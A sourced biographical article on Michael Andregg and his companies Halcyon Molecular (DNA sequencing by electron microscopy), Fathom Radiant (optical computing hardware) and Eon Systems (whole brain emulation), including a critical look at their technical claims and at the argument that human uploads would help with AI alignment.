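# Michael Andregg: Halcyon Molecular, Fathom Radiant and Eon Systems

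## Who Michael Andregg is, and his first company, Halcyon Molecular

Michael Andregg is an American who has founded three technology companies. Halcyon Molecular tried to read DNA with electron microscopes. Fathom Computing, later called Fathom Radiant, built optical hardware for neural networks. Eon Systems, the most recent, is trying to emulate brains in software.

Eon aims to achieve whole brain emulation, which means running a software model of a particular brain, based on a scan of it, in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value.

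He is easy to confuse with Michael Murphy Andregg, who was born in 1951 and writes about the causes of war. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, mistakenly puts the older man's biography on its speaker page, *Michael Andregg*, above the founder's talks from 2022 to 2025 on optical computing and human brain emulation. The founder's middle name is Lee, as shown on the Halcyon patent application *Scanning Transmission Electron Microscopy for Polymer Sequencing* (Own, Andregg and Andregg, 2013).

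### From Tucson to Silicon Valley

Halcyon began with Michael's younger brother, William. In 2001, in a Tucson bookshop, William decided that a normal lifespan was too short for everything he wanted to do, and that he would have to solve some problems in biology first. He settled on DNA sequencing, reading the order of the four chemical units, or bases, along a strand of DNA. William came from physics and knew little biology. Michael, who had a background in molecular biology, joined him a few months later. He said they had found a statistic that cancer, heart disease and stroke kill 100,000 people a day, and he no longer wanted to leave the problem to other scientists. *Silicon Valley* (Hodgkinson, 2011), a profile for the British newspaper *The Independent*, gives the fullest account of these years, mostly in the brothers' own words.

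They spent student-loan money on three feet of laboratory bench at the University of Arizona and worked there at night, when nobody else wanted the electron microscopes. Then they left the university and lived through the middle of the decade on about $200,000 in loans from friends and family. In March 2008 they borrowed more money to fly to California, where a contact at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was going to make components for them, but the contact postponed. A friend was driving to BIL, an informal gathering held alongside the TED conference in Monterey, and they went along.

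Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal and a partner in the venture-capital firm Founders Fund, was at BIL only because his web browser had crashed during his application to TED. Michael talked to him for twenty minutes, thinking Nosek was a graduate student. The brothers showed him recent images, Nosek later visited their laboratory, and Founders Fund invested $500,000 that year.

In April 2008, while living in hotel rooms, they built their first "threader", a device for laying out single strands of DNA. The rest of their method depended on this device. The company moved to a rented house, outgrew it, and then moved to a mansion in Los Altos Hills, where it kept a borrowed million-dollar microscope in the garage and did molecular biology in the staff kitchen. In May 2010 it took 50,000 square feet of space in Redwood City. It had about 50 staff by then, and Michael was its chief technology officer.

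Accounts disagree on when Halcyon was founded. The Org's career profile, *Michael Andregg*, lists him as founder and chief technology officer from 2002 to 2012, but Hodgkinson dates the founding to 2008, as do reports of the company's closure in 2012. The earlier date fits the start of the brothers' work, and the later one fits the arrival of outside money. They first filed for a patent in October 2007, and *Sequencing Nucleic Acid Polymers with Electron Microscopy* (Andregg and Andregg, 2009) cites that filing as the origin of their claim. The Org also credits Michael with a degree in molecular biology from Arizona, where he studied from 2000 to 2002. Two years is short for a degree, and Hodgkinson, who interviewed him, calls both brothers college drop-outs.

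### How the method was supposed to work

Sequencing machines read a human genome in pieces, which software then fits together by their overlaps. William compared this to a jigsaw. Sanger sequencing, the method used for the first human genome, produced 10 to 20 million pieces, many of which looked identical, and he expected Halcyon's method to produce thousands. The identical pieces are the main difficulty, because much of the genome consists of repeated sequence and a piece shorter than its repeat could have come from any of the copies. A piece that extends past both ends of the repeat can be placed by the unique sequence on either side.

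So the figure that mattered was read length, the length of DNA that a method reads in one go. The common methods of the time managed under 500 bases. A federal grant that supported the Halcyon work, in the database Grantome, projected at least 150,000 and possibly two to four million. (At 150,000 bases a piece, three billion bases still make some 20,000 pieces, so William's "thousands" assumed reads well above the minimum.)

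The brothers proposed to read pieces that long by looking at them with an electron microscope. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested the idea in 1959, and Bleloch, Own and colleagues counted five decades of attempts since then in *DNA Sequencing by Electron Microscopy*, a Halcyon conference abstract from 2011. A transmission electron microscope sends a beam of electrons through a sample and forms an image from the way the atoms scatter them. DNA consists of light atoms, which scatter very little, so a bare strand is nearly invisible, and a beam strong enough to show it destroys the strand before anyone can read it.

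The usual solution is to attach heavy atoms to the bases. Osmium, for instance, shows up as a bright dot, and with a chemical that binds mainly to one kind of base, the dots mark where that base sits. Researchers had such labels in the 1970s, but they could not prepare the specimen well enough, according to a 1979 review that Andregg and Andregg quote in their patent application. They could not control how the strand landed on its support, so the bases were unevenly spaced and nobody could work out the sequence from their positions.

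Molecular threading was the brothers' answer to that problem. Michael traced the idea to a swimming pool in Tucson, where he floated on the surface, imagined himself as a molecule and wondered how something might pull him out. Payne, Andregg and colleagues (2013), in *Molecular Threading*, describe the procedure, which is almost as simple as that:

1. Draw a glass rod out into a very fine needle and dip the tip in dissolved acrylic plastic. The coating sticks to DNA and repels water.
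2. Push the tip into a droplet of DNA solution, where one or more strands attach to it.
3. Withdraw the needle. The strand comes out into the air behind it while surface tension at the edge of the droplet pulls the other way, which stretches the strand straight.
4. Lower the needle to a dry surface next to the droplet. The strand sticks there and the needle comes away clean.
5. Shift the needle sideways, typically by a thousandth of a millimetre, and repeat. A computer-controlled positioner can do this more than ten times a second.

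In the complete sequencer, threading came between a chemical step and an imaging step. The chemists divided a DNA sample into portions and labelled a different base in each. After threading, the strands lay on a membrane less than five nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A scanning transmission electron microscope, which sweeps a fine beam across the sample point by point, took thousands of overlapping images without an operator. Software then traced the backbone of each strand, located the labels along it, and combined the data from all the portions into one sequence.

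### What the team showed

The 2011 abstract shows a 20-nanometre stretch of DNA with single osmium atoms visible on it, which the team imaged at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but it contains no sequence. A person's DNA is about 6.4 billion bases, or two metres of double strand. (The abstract has "6.4million", evidently a slip, since two metres of DNA needs billions.) At atomic resolution that is some 400 billion pixels, and in the abstract Bleloch and colleagues estimate that seeing each base once would take ten days or more of continuous imaging at a typical fast scanning speed. That is over a thousand times slower than the grant application had projected from models, which was a genome in under ten minutes for under $100.

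Threading held up best. The 2013 paper, published in *PLOS ONE* a year after Halcyon closed, compared it with molecular combing, the standard technique, in which the retreating edge of a droplet drags DNA straight across a surface. Threaded strands strayed less than 10 nanometres from a straight line over more than 1,000 nanometres, while combed strands often strayed ten times as far. The direction of 120 threads, each about 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, had a standard deviation of 1.16 degrees. Threads could also lie less than 100 nanometres apart, compared with one to ten micrometres for combed strands.

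For sequencing, though, the method's weaknesses matter more. Payne and colleagues could not tell how many strands the needle had picked up until they looked at the result under high magnification. In one image, one thread held about four times as much DNA as the thinnest ones. The method needed single strands, but many threads seemed to be hairpins, which are strands doubled back on themselves. In one showcased array, roughly a third of the attempts left no usable thread. A stronger DNA solution raised the success rate above 90 per cent but put more strands into each thread, so it was hard to get both high yield and single strands. Short DNA failed altogether at the usual pulling distance. Payne and colleagues also write that they selected good results for their pictures, and that "much work is needed" before threading could be used for large-scale sequencing.

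Halcyon also fell short of the planned density and speed. The grant called for strands three nanometres apart, at least thirty times closer than Halcyon managed if its spacing is taken as 100 nanometres. Two metres of DNA would make 50,000 threads of 40 micrometres each, and one needle handling ten threads a second would need well over an hour, even if every attempt worked. For this reason the team had sketched arrays of many needles and made prototypes.

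A second 2013 conference abstract, *First Nucleotide Sequence Data from an Electron Microscopy Based DNA Sequencer*, by Own, Bleloch and colleagues, reports the one attempt to read an actual sequence. They had tried several dozen labels and found that clusters of more than five heavy atoms worked better than single atoms, because the microscope could find them at lower resolution. They estimated that this made reading 25 to 100 times faster. Using a cluster of six rhenium atoms, they read a known test sequence of 30 bases by merging 21 repeats of it.

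The density of labels along the strand was right, but their order was wrong at the scale of neighbouring bases. The team suspected that labels were clumping together and that the flexible tethers attaching them let them settle several bases away from their own. The tethers were a few nanometres long, while the stretched bases were only about 0.6 nanometres apart. A shorter tether would help, but the labels' bulky clusters would then start to get in each other's way.

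"First nucleotide sequence data" is a generous description of that, because a sequence is the order of the bases, and the order was the part that failed. It is still a real advance on 1979. The brothers had gone a long way towards solving the specimen problem that stopped their predecessors, but they found that the label chemistry, which their predecessors thought they had under control, was not precise enough once the strand lay straight.

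Even if the team had fixed the labels, the best case was a hundredfold gain on the ten-day estimate. That would still have left almost two and a half hours of microscope time to see each base once, and the 30-base test had relied on about twenty readings of each base. Each further kind of label would have required another round. Faster microscopes, or many in parallel, might have closed the gap, but nothing in the published work shows how to do that for $100.

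### Money and people

The $500,000 from Founders Fund in 2008 was Halcyon's first sizeable investment. By the move to Redwood City in May 2010, the company had $5.3 million in the bank, and in August 2010 it raised another $20.5 million. Hodgkinson attributes the $20.5 million to Elon Musk, the co-founder of SpaceX, and mentions no other investor. Foresight Institute's *Precise mechanical manipulation of individual long DNA molecules*, which reprints a company news release, names Nosek, Peter Thiel and Musk as the investors. Fierce Biotech's *Buzz*, a trade-press item on the closure, lists Founders Fund and Musk. Neither breaks down the August round. Musk certainly invested and sat on the board, but Hodgkinson is the only source for the claim that he supplied all $20.5 million.

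The US National Institutes of Health also funded the threading and sequencing work, and one of its institutes gave Dean Toste, a chemist at Berkeley, $436,000 over two years to develop heavy-atom labels with Halcyon, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Advanced Sequencing Technology Awards 2010* (2011).

The most senior scientific recruit was Andrew Bleloch, who had run the SuperSTEM electron microscopy laboratory at Daresbury in England. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Andrew Bleloch* lists him as Halcyon's director of microscopy. He told Hodgkinson that he had only recently come across the brothers' ideas about life extension and was now "an enthusiastic convert". Christopher Own adapted a commercial microscope to run automatically. Chris Melville directed chemistry, and Kent Kemmish was on the founding team. George Church, the Harvard geneticist, advised the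 company, and members of his laboratory helped measure how well threading worked.

The 2011 abstract also lists an "R. Koene" as an author. This is Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who helped establish whole brain emulation as a field. Koene writes on his personal website, *hello, world!*, that he joined Halcyon in 2010 as director of analysis. *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, lists him in that post until 2012.

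Explaining why he joined, Koene describes Halcyon as a way to raise funds from DNA sequencing for more ambitious projects in nanotechnology, robotics and brain emulation. If that was the plan, Andregg's later work on brain emulation continued in the same direction. But Koene was writing years afterwards about a company he had joined to pursue his own lifelong goal, and in 2011 the brothers spoke to Hodgkinson only about disease and lifespan. It seems safe to say that people at Halcyon were discussing brain emulation by 2010, but it is harder to judge how much it shaped the company's plans.

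### The closure

On 17 February 2012, the British company Oxford Nanopore (2012) presented DNA sequence data from a new kind of machine and announced a version the size of a USB stick. Nanopore sequencing passes a strand of DNA and an electric current of ions through the same tiny hole. The four bases differ slightly in size, so each changes the current differently, and the machine reads the sequence from these changes. UC Santa Cruz (2022) traces the idea to the biochemist David Deamer.

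Oxford Nanopore was offering very long reads from single molecules, which had been Halcyon's main selling point, and its machine needed neither heavy-atom labels nor an electron microscope. The portable model was to cost $900. Within days of the announcement, Musk told the news site PandoDaily that nobody was leaving Halcyon and that he was "committed to supporting them for years to come", in remarks reproduced in *Next task for genome sequencing companies* (Arrison, 2012). He said that if the rival technology worked, Halcyon would switch from reading genes to writing them.

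Six months later, the company had shut down. FDAnews' *Halcyon Molecular Shutdown Reported* (2012) reported the closure on 21 August. Schubarth wrote in *Halcyon Molecular Runs Out of Cash, Shuts Down Quietly* that Halcyon had reportedly spent everything it had raised, more than $20 million, and had been looking for a new strategy since Oxford Nanopore's announcement. Both this report and Fierce Biotech's rely on one story from the technology site GigaOm, which cited unnamed sources, and neither quotes the Andreggs.

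All these reports give competition as the explanation, which is probably right but incomplete. When Halcyon closed, Oxford Nanopore had announced a product but was not yet selling one. Even in 2013, Own and colleagues wrote that nanopore sequencing had not demonstrated long reads or a low enough error rate for a commercial launch. They were hardly neutral, but Halcyon did close before its rival had proved itself in the market. Halcyon's own results suggest a second reason. After four years of funding it could not put 30 known bases in the right order, and an investor deciding whether to pay for several more years now had a simpler technology to compare it with.

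Aeon Biowares, a Palo Alto firm with Melville as chief executive and Kemmish as chief technology officer, acquired the rights to molecular threading. When the threading paper appeared in 2013, Kemmish called the technique one of the most advanced nanotechnologies in existence, but said it was still in "pre-commercial development". Two patents on the automated microscope, which name Michael Andregg among the inventors, went to Own's company Mochii and were issued in 2013 and 2015. Trea's patent listing *Michael Andregg* still has the US patent on the sequencing method under Halcyon's name, though that may only reflect who owned it when it was issued in April 2012, four months before the shutdown. The Canadian application for the same method has lapsed.

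## Fathom Computing and Fathom Radiant: optical hardware for neural networks

After Halcyon closed in 2012, Michael Andregg worked on superconducting logic, which uses circuits cold enough to carry current without resistance and represents bits with single quanta of magnetic flux. According to the speaker biography in his 2023 workshop talk, *How much compute is needed to run a human brain emulation*, he also made devices in silicon and niobium himself. The biography gives no dates or employer.

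He and William then founded Fathom Computing. Its founding is usually dated to 2014, as in *Fathom Computing*, an entry in Bouncewatch's investor database. The Org lists Michael as co-founding it in 2018, which must be wrong, because the brothers first filed for its main patent in October 2016. An earlier date is possible, because Sched's *Michael Andregg*, a profile on the 2013 schedule site of the machine-learning conference NIPS, lists him as "Fathom CSO", or chief science officer. But the profile is undated, and he may have edited it after the conference.

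He later became chief executive. His profile (michael.andregg) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, gives that title and lists his work as fundraising, recruiting, long-term strategy, company culture and some technical areas, "especially multicore fiber". The profile is also undated, but it uses the name Fathom Computing, so he probably took over before the company became Fathom Radiant.

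When Austin, Andregg and colleagues filed the patent *Optical shuffle computation network* (2022) in September 2020, the applicant was Fathom Computing of Palo Alto. By the time the patent issued in September 2022, it belonged to Fathom Radiant, PBC, of Boulder, Colorado. The Org dates the name change to 2021, which is consistent with the patent. Robert Weverka, an inventor on both of the company's main patents, already lived in Boulder and had been patenting optical interconnects since the early 1990s.

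The company's goal hardly changed over this time. It wanted hardware that could train neural networks as big as a human brain. According to the Colorado Photonics Industry Association's member listing, *Fathom Radiant*, the company was founded because the brain has about 125 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and the largest artificial networks have far fewer. Fathom tried two quite different ways of using light to reach that scale.

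### Doing the arithmetic with light

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. Each artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products, so a whole layer of neurons multiplies a vector of inputs by a matrix of weights.

Light can do the multiplying and the adding. Suppose a neuron has inputs of 0.8 and 0.2, with weights of 0.5 and 0.9. The strengths of two beams represent the inputs. Each beam passes through a pixel that transmits a fraction of the light equal to the weight, which leaves 0.40 and 0.18. A lens then combines the beams, adding their strengths to give 0.58. A full grid of pixels, with one column for each neuron, gives the output of the whole layer in a single pass.

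A design from the 1970s could do this for only one vector at a time, and a mechanism had to move a transparency to bring in the next one. Andregg, Andregg and colleagues (2018), in *Wavelength Multiplexed Matrix-Matrix Multiplier*, got round this by giving each vector its own colour:

1. Optics fan the light out by wavelength, and a first panel of pixels imprints a different vector on each colour.
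2. The colours merge and pass together through a second panel, which holds the weights.
3. A lens adds up the light from each set of products. The light is spatially coherent, meaning that its waves keep a fixed relation to one another across the beam, so the sum appears as a narrow central spot. A slit or filter blocks everything else.
4. A grating separates the colours again, and each one delivers the answer for its own vector.

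With K vectors of L numbers each, and M neurons, the machine does K × L × M multiplications per clock cycle, but the weights need only L × M pixels. If K, L and M are all 1,000, a million pixels do a billion multiplications at once. This parallelism was the scheme's main attraction, and Andregg and colleagues argue that it is hard to get any other way.

The drawback is that the numbers are analogue. A detector reads brightness with some noise, which causes errors that a digital chip would not make. A neural network also needs a non-linear step between its layers, which lenses and pixels of this kind cannot provide, so the signal has to go back into electronics after each layer.

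In February 2018 Fathom announced a prototype that had trained several networks, including a long short-term memory network, a type suited to sequences such as text. *Optical Computing Startup Demos Training of Neural Networks* (Feldman, 2018) reports that the company called this the first training of a programmable multi-layer network on an optical computer. On its best run, the prototype read 90 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, while conventional software had been getting more than 99 per cent for years. The prototype showed that a network could learn on optical hardware, which was new if the company was right, but it was far from competing with a graphics processor (GPU), the chip normally used for this work.

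Fathom promised much more. It said that one "Light Processing Unit" might take over the deep-learning work of an entire supercomputer, and that researchers would be able to use the first systems over the cloud in a couple of years. There is no sign that it ever offered such a system.

Other groups got further with optical arithmetic. In *Building What Comes Next*, the rival company Lightmatter describes a processor with four photonic chips that runs the image-recognition network ResNet at close to electronic precision, though the chips also rely on about 50 billion transistors. Multiplying two whole matrices in one step, as the Fathom patent proposed, was still a research topic in 2025, when *Single-Shot Matrix-Matrix Multiplication Optical Tensor* reported a processor that does it. The paper describes existing optical designs as either limited in parallelism or very hard to scale up. So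 the Andreggs had picked a real opportunity, but it needed far more than two years of work.

### Carrying the data with light

Fathom's second approach left the arithmetic to electronics and used light only to carry data between processors. TREA's patent list *Robert T. Weverka* shows the change. Every Fathom application it lists after the multiplier is about moving light from one place to another, starting with a fibre connector published in October 2020. A company could pursue both approaches. MIT News' *Startup Lightmatter accelerates progress toward light speed computing* lists an AI chip and an optical interconnect as Lightmatter's first two products.

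The argument for an optical interconnect is that wires have improved less than transistors. In a plain wire, delay grows with the square of the length. Even with amplifiers along the wire, delay and power use still grow in proportion to length. Austin and colleagues explain that the long wires in a modern chip take more time and energy than the switches they connect, and that the slow, power-hungry parts of neural networks are memory access and signal routing. Adding processors helps little if they are waiting for data.

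Optical links usually leave a chip at its edge. Doubling a chip's length and width gives it four times the area for processors but only twice the edge for connections. Fathom's design sends light straight out of the chip's surface instead, so the number of channels can grow with the area.

The surface is divided into tiles, each with many tiny transmitters under a pair of small lenses. The lenses turn a transmitter's position within its tile into the angle of its beam, and lenses at the far end turn the angle back into a position. The tile number and position number swap, so the seventh transmitter in the third tile always reaches the third receiver in the seventh tile. Each tile therefore has a direct link to every tile on the other side.

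This pattern also allows data to move a long way using only very short wires. A block of data from tile 1 arrives spread out, with one piece in the first position of every receiving tile. If each receiving tile shifts its piece by one position and the light then goes back through the same lenses, the whole block lands in tile 2, so a shift of one position becomes a move of one full tile.

In this first version, the chips had to sit next to the lenses. *Optical Shuffle Computation Network Using Multicore Fiber Arrays* (2022) removes that restriction with multicore fibre, which has several light-carrying cores in one strand. Each core serves one transmitter, so the chips can be elsewhere and only the fibre ends need to be at the lenses. The example in the drawings has 36 fibres with 36 cores each, or 1,296 channels.

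Fathom claimed a record for its multicore fibre, but the application gives no number to support it. It describes a successful connection to a fibre with "many, many cores", and the sentence that should give the count reads "Example cores or more have been used". For the interconnect as a whole, the company promised low latency, high bandwidth, low power and a single machine with the network capacity of a supercomputer, also without figures.

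Fathom's diagnosis has held up better than its claims. In March 2026 the glass company Corning was selling multicore fibre for AI data centres, and Robbins (2026) wrote in *Corning Multicore Fiber* that the data centres' networks were running out of physical room for cables. This is a seller's account, but it describes the kind of shortage Fathom had expected.

### Was it meant to make AI safer?

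Andregg set up Fathom as a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Fathom's purpose was to advance machine intelligence "for the benefit of all". On his forum profile, Andregg describes the hardware as "aiming at beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and lists AI safety among his main interests.

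In *What is Fathom Radiant's theory of change?*, a forum user quoted the company's technical pitch and its stated mission, to "make a difference in how safely advanced AI systems are developed and deployed". The user could see how the interconnect would make models more capable, but asked how it was supposed to advance safety. Andregg does not seem to have replied. His forum profile shows only one comment, thanking someone for a tip about another matter.

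The nearest thing to an answer is the company description on Bouncewatch, which says Fathom Radiant aims to play a crucial role in the AI technology stack. Presumably the idea was that a supplier the leading laboratories depended on could influence who got the hardware and on what terms. Fathom would have had to succeed and be hard to replace, and Feldman could already name three other optical-computing companies in 2018. The charter would have bound Fathom but not its customers. The direct effect of success would have been that people could train larger models sooner, which the company advertised, promising "models that are far larger than anything yet conceived". On the public evidence, the forum user had the stronger argument, although the hardware never reached the market and so can have done little harm.

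### Investors and what became of the company

Built In Colorado's profile *Fathom Radiant* names Khosla Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture-capital firm, and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos as investors, along with "many others". The profile is the company's own account and gives no amounts, and no independent record confirms either name. Bouncewatch lists Playground Global, Lionheart Ventures, 7percent Ventures and Outsized Ventures as investors in a €2 million seed round in July 2020. Both lists could be right, since they may describe different rounds. The profile also gives the company 39 employees, and €2 million would not pay that many people for long, so the company almost certainly had other funding. PL Network's *Fathom Radiant*, an entry in the directory of the technology company Protocol Labs, puts the company at "Series A", the stage after seed funding, but gives no amount or date.

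The same profile says the founding team had earlier started companies with more than $500 million in "exits", meaning sales or stock-market listings. Halcyon cannot account for much of that, given how it ended.

It is unclear what happened to Fathom Radiant, as there is no public record of a product launch, a sale or a closure. The company advertised for engineers to package optical and electronic parts together in an undated job listing, *Advanced Packaging Engineer*. Andregg was still representing the company in May 2023. Its last dated trace is a patent application on making and aligning arrays of tiny lenses, which the US patent office published on 5 October 2023. Applications are usually published about 18 months after the first filing, so the work was probably older. The Org lists Andregg as founder of Eon Systems from 2024 and gives no end date for his role at Fathom.

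### How much computing a brain needs

In May 2023, Andregg spoke at a meeting in Oxfordshire on whole brain emulation. The organisers hoped that software based directly on human brains might share human values, and some participants wanted it to arrive before unaligned AI. Randal Koene, his former colleague at Halcyon, also spoke. Andregg was probably already interested in the subject, since his undated Sched profile lists connectomics among his interests.

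His talk was about the computer such an emulation would run on. According to the summary in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he divided the requirement into memory, processors and interconnect. He thought the total, which the summary does not include, might be less daunting than people assumed if a circuit-level simulation was enough. He said most estimates overlooked communication. He put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second and expected the computing requirements to fall over the next five to ten years.

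A rough calculation shows why he singled out communication. The inputs here are illustrative, apart from Fathom's count of 125 trillion synapses and Andregg's network price:

| Part | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 bytes per synapse | 1 petabyte (a million gigabytes) |
| Processing | 1 signal per synapse per second, 10 operations each | about 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| Interconnect | every signal crosses the network with a 40-bit address | 5 million gigabits per second, or $50 million |

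The processing figure is surprisingly small. Joe Carlsmith reached a similar one by other means in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10²¹. At the prices he quoted, ten V100 GPUs at about $10,000 each would supply 10¹⁵. But a V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes, so it would take about 30,000 of them to store the petabyte. With the brain spread over that many chips, most signals have to travel between them, and that is the problem Fathom's interconnect was for. (The $50 million is on the high side. A good program would send one message to each chip that needed it, instead of one to every synapse.)

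Carlsmith, though, was estimating what it takes to match a brain's abilities, whereas an emulation has to reproduce a particular brain. That may need much more detail than a count of synapses provides, and two other speakers at the workshop gave reasons to think so. Barry Bentley reported that in the worm *C. elegans*, synapses connect only about 1 per cent of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated, which suggests that much of the signalling takes other routes. Renaud Jolivet argued that emulation research neglects glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, and said there were no good computational models of what they do.

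Andregg stressed that people overlook the building of models. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* makes the same point by dividing the problem into scanning, which finds out how a particular brain is wired, and "functionalization", which works out the rules its neurons follow. Each is useless without the other, and a faster computer doesn't provide either one.

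## Eon Systems: the brain-emulation company and his case for it

Andregg founded Eon Systems in 2024, the year after the workshop, and is its chief executive. The Org and Simplify's *Eon Systems*, a job-site profile, both give 2024 as the founding year. The company is in San Francisco and, like Fathom Radiant, is a public benefit corporation. It plans to emulate a mouse first and people later.

### People and money

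Aurelia Song is Eon's co-founder and chief science officer. According to Untapped Ventures, an Eon investor, Song studied under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky at MIT and also leads Nectome, which researches how brains physically form memories. Philip Shiu led the work on the 2024 computer model of a fruit fly's brain that Eon connected to a simulated body in March 2026.

The role of Alexander Wissner-Gross, who announced that demonstration, is less clear. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives the title "co-founder and founding advisor", but the company's website lists Wissner-Gross only as an advisor. Two other versions of the site, *Upload the Human* and *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, also leave Wissner-Gross off the staff list, so the role was probably not full-time. Both versions are undated, sit outside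 Eon's own domain and may be drafts, so claims found only there are weak evidence of the company's official position.

Eon's advisors include the neuroscientist Konrad Körding, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram and George Church, who also advised Halcyon. Two other advisors have written about brain emulation for years. Anders Sandberg co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for the field and co-chaired the 2023 workshop, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote a book on what a society of emulated people would be like.

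Protocol Labs led Eon's seed round of $3.5 million. Untapped's announcement of the round has no date, but it mentions a mouse-brain map that the Allen Institute and Princeton published in April 2025, so it came out then or later. The money may have arrived earlier, since Eon was already hiring in November 2024. (Untapped describes the map as a whole mouse brain. It covered about a cubic millimetre.)

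Eon has not publicly announced a second funding round. It was looking for one in March 2026 to pay for work on mice and eventually humans, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), an interview summary that spells the company's name "Eoghan". In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion, nearly 300 times Eon's seed round.

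### How Eon plans to emulate a mouse

The planned pipeline has five steps:

1. Preserve the brain chemically, stain it and embed it in a gel that swells, which stretches the tissue evenly in every direction.
2. Cut the tissue into thousands of slices.
3. Photograph every slice with a large set of light microscopes working in parallel.
4. Use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice and find its synapses, which gives the connectome.
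5. Use a machine-learning model to predict from each neuron's anatomy how it will fire, then run all the predicted neurons together.

The swelling makes light microscopes usable. Light microscopes blur details closer together than roughly 200 nanometres, and picking out individual synapses takes a resolution of about 15. If the tissue swells to 16 times its original width, 15 nanometres become 240. Januszewski and Jain (2025), in *A new light on neural connections*, reported the first use of light microscopy to map every neuron and connection in a block of brain tissue, and found that it worked as well as electron microscopy. Light microscopy also lets researchers label particular receptor proteins, which look alike under an electron microscope. The brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio (2024) expected a single mouse connectome made with electron microscopy to cost more than the Human Genome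 Project.

Tracing neurons is mostly labour. Software makes mistakes, and experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting them in one sample of human cortex. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, according to Nemitz (2026), *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, so correcting them all at that rate would take about 245 million hours. Untapped expects AI to make proofreading 1,000 times cheaper. If the hours fell by the same factor, the work would take one person about 120 years full-time, which a large team could manage.

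The fifth step is the least certain. Eon Systems' *Neuroscience Functional Recording Lead* (2025), an August job listing, describes the plan. Eon would record living mouse neurons, first in a dish, then in brain slices and live mice. It would mainly use voltage imaging, in which a fluorescent marker changes brightness with a cell's voltage. It would also scan tissue in detail and train a model to predict activity from anatomy, which Eon calls "structure-to-function translation".

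In *Upload the Human*, Eon claims 70 per cent accuracy at this and calls the remaining gap "a data problem, not a science problem". The claim is hard to assess because Eon does not explain what the 70 per cent measures. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so a model that always predicted silence would be right for more than 99 per cent of milliseconds.

Another problem is scientific, and more data of this kind would not solve it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes how a neuron responds now from how its synapses change over hours and days. Researchers understand the first fairly well. To learn the second, they would have to watch the same synapses over time, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. Without the rules for how synapses change,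 an emulation cannot learn or form lasting memories.

### The two-year target

At least twice, Eon has given itself two years to emulate a mouse. In *Neural Tissue Processing Scientist*, a job listing that was online by November 2024, the company promised "a fully emulated digital twin of a mouse within the next two years", which meant late 2026. It repeated the promise word for word in *Microscopy Builder/Mechanical Engineer* (2025) in September 2025, which moved the deadline to late 2027. By June 2026, the company's mission as stated in its *Lab Technician* listing was to "help bring human intelligence into the digital age", and no longer mentioned a mouse or a deadline.

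In *Upload the Human*, Eon claims to have scanned 1.35 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 35 per cent of all the neural tissue anyone has scanned. The other version of the site, probably the later one, gives 1.81 cubic millimetres and 47 per cent. Both percentages imply that only about 3.85 cubic millimetres had been scanned worldwide. But Eon's additional tissue should have raised that total, which would make the second percentage about 42.

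A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so by the higher figure Eon had scanned less than 0.5 per cent of one. The company said it was scanning one cubic millimetre a month and speeding up. At one cubic millimetre a month, a whole mouse brain would take more than 40 years. Finishing in two years would require scanning about 20 times faster.

By djbinder's figures, a standard microscope using the method that Januszewski and Jain described covers about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. Matching Eon's claimed speed would take nine of these microscopes, and meeting its two-year target would take about 190. At a few hundred thousand dollars each, those 190 would cost many times the seed round. Eon claims to have built a microscope 100 times cheaper. If that is true, it could afford the scanning, but it would still lack the tracing and the neuron models.

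*Upload the Human* prices human uploads at $7 million a person in "Year 2", falling to $100,000 by "Year 6". The first uploads would take four months each. A human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's, so finishing in four months would require scanning 300,000 cubic millimetres a month, compared with the one cubic millimetre a month that Eon reported.

### Why Andregg thinks uploads would help

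In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, a thread posted on 8 March, Andregg (2026) gives three reasons to emulate brains: to understand the brain and treat its diseases, to discover the algorithms that evolution found for intelligence, and to upload people. Most of his argument is about the third.

Andregg assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is coming. For him the open questions are what form it takes and who gets to take part. He thinks that, by default, a few laboratories will build opaque systems and everyone else will have to hope they are aligned. His alternative is the "hi-fi upload", a copy faithful enough to feel like the original person. It would keep that person's values, memories, relationships and moral intuitions, but it would not fall ill or die, and its owner could edit it. It could also run faster than real time and so keep up with AI, because transistors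 are a billion times faster than neurons.

The organisers of the 2023 workshop had hoped for much the same thing. Eon's *Upload the Human* goes further and calls a digital human "aligned by definition".

But a perfect upload is aligned only with the person it came from. Everyone else would have to trust that person, who might now be able to make copies of themselves and think faster than other people. That is quite close to the situation Andregg objects to, with a few uploaded people in place of a few laboratories. This objection to uploading would be much weaker if everyone could afford it, but the first uploads would matter most and be the most expensive.

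### Would the values survive?

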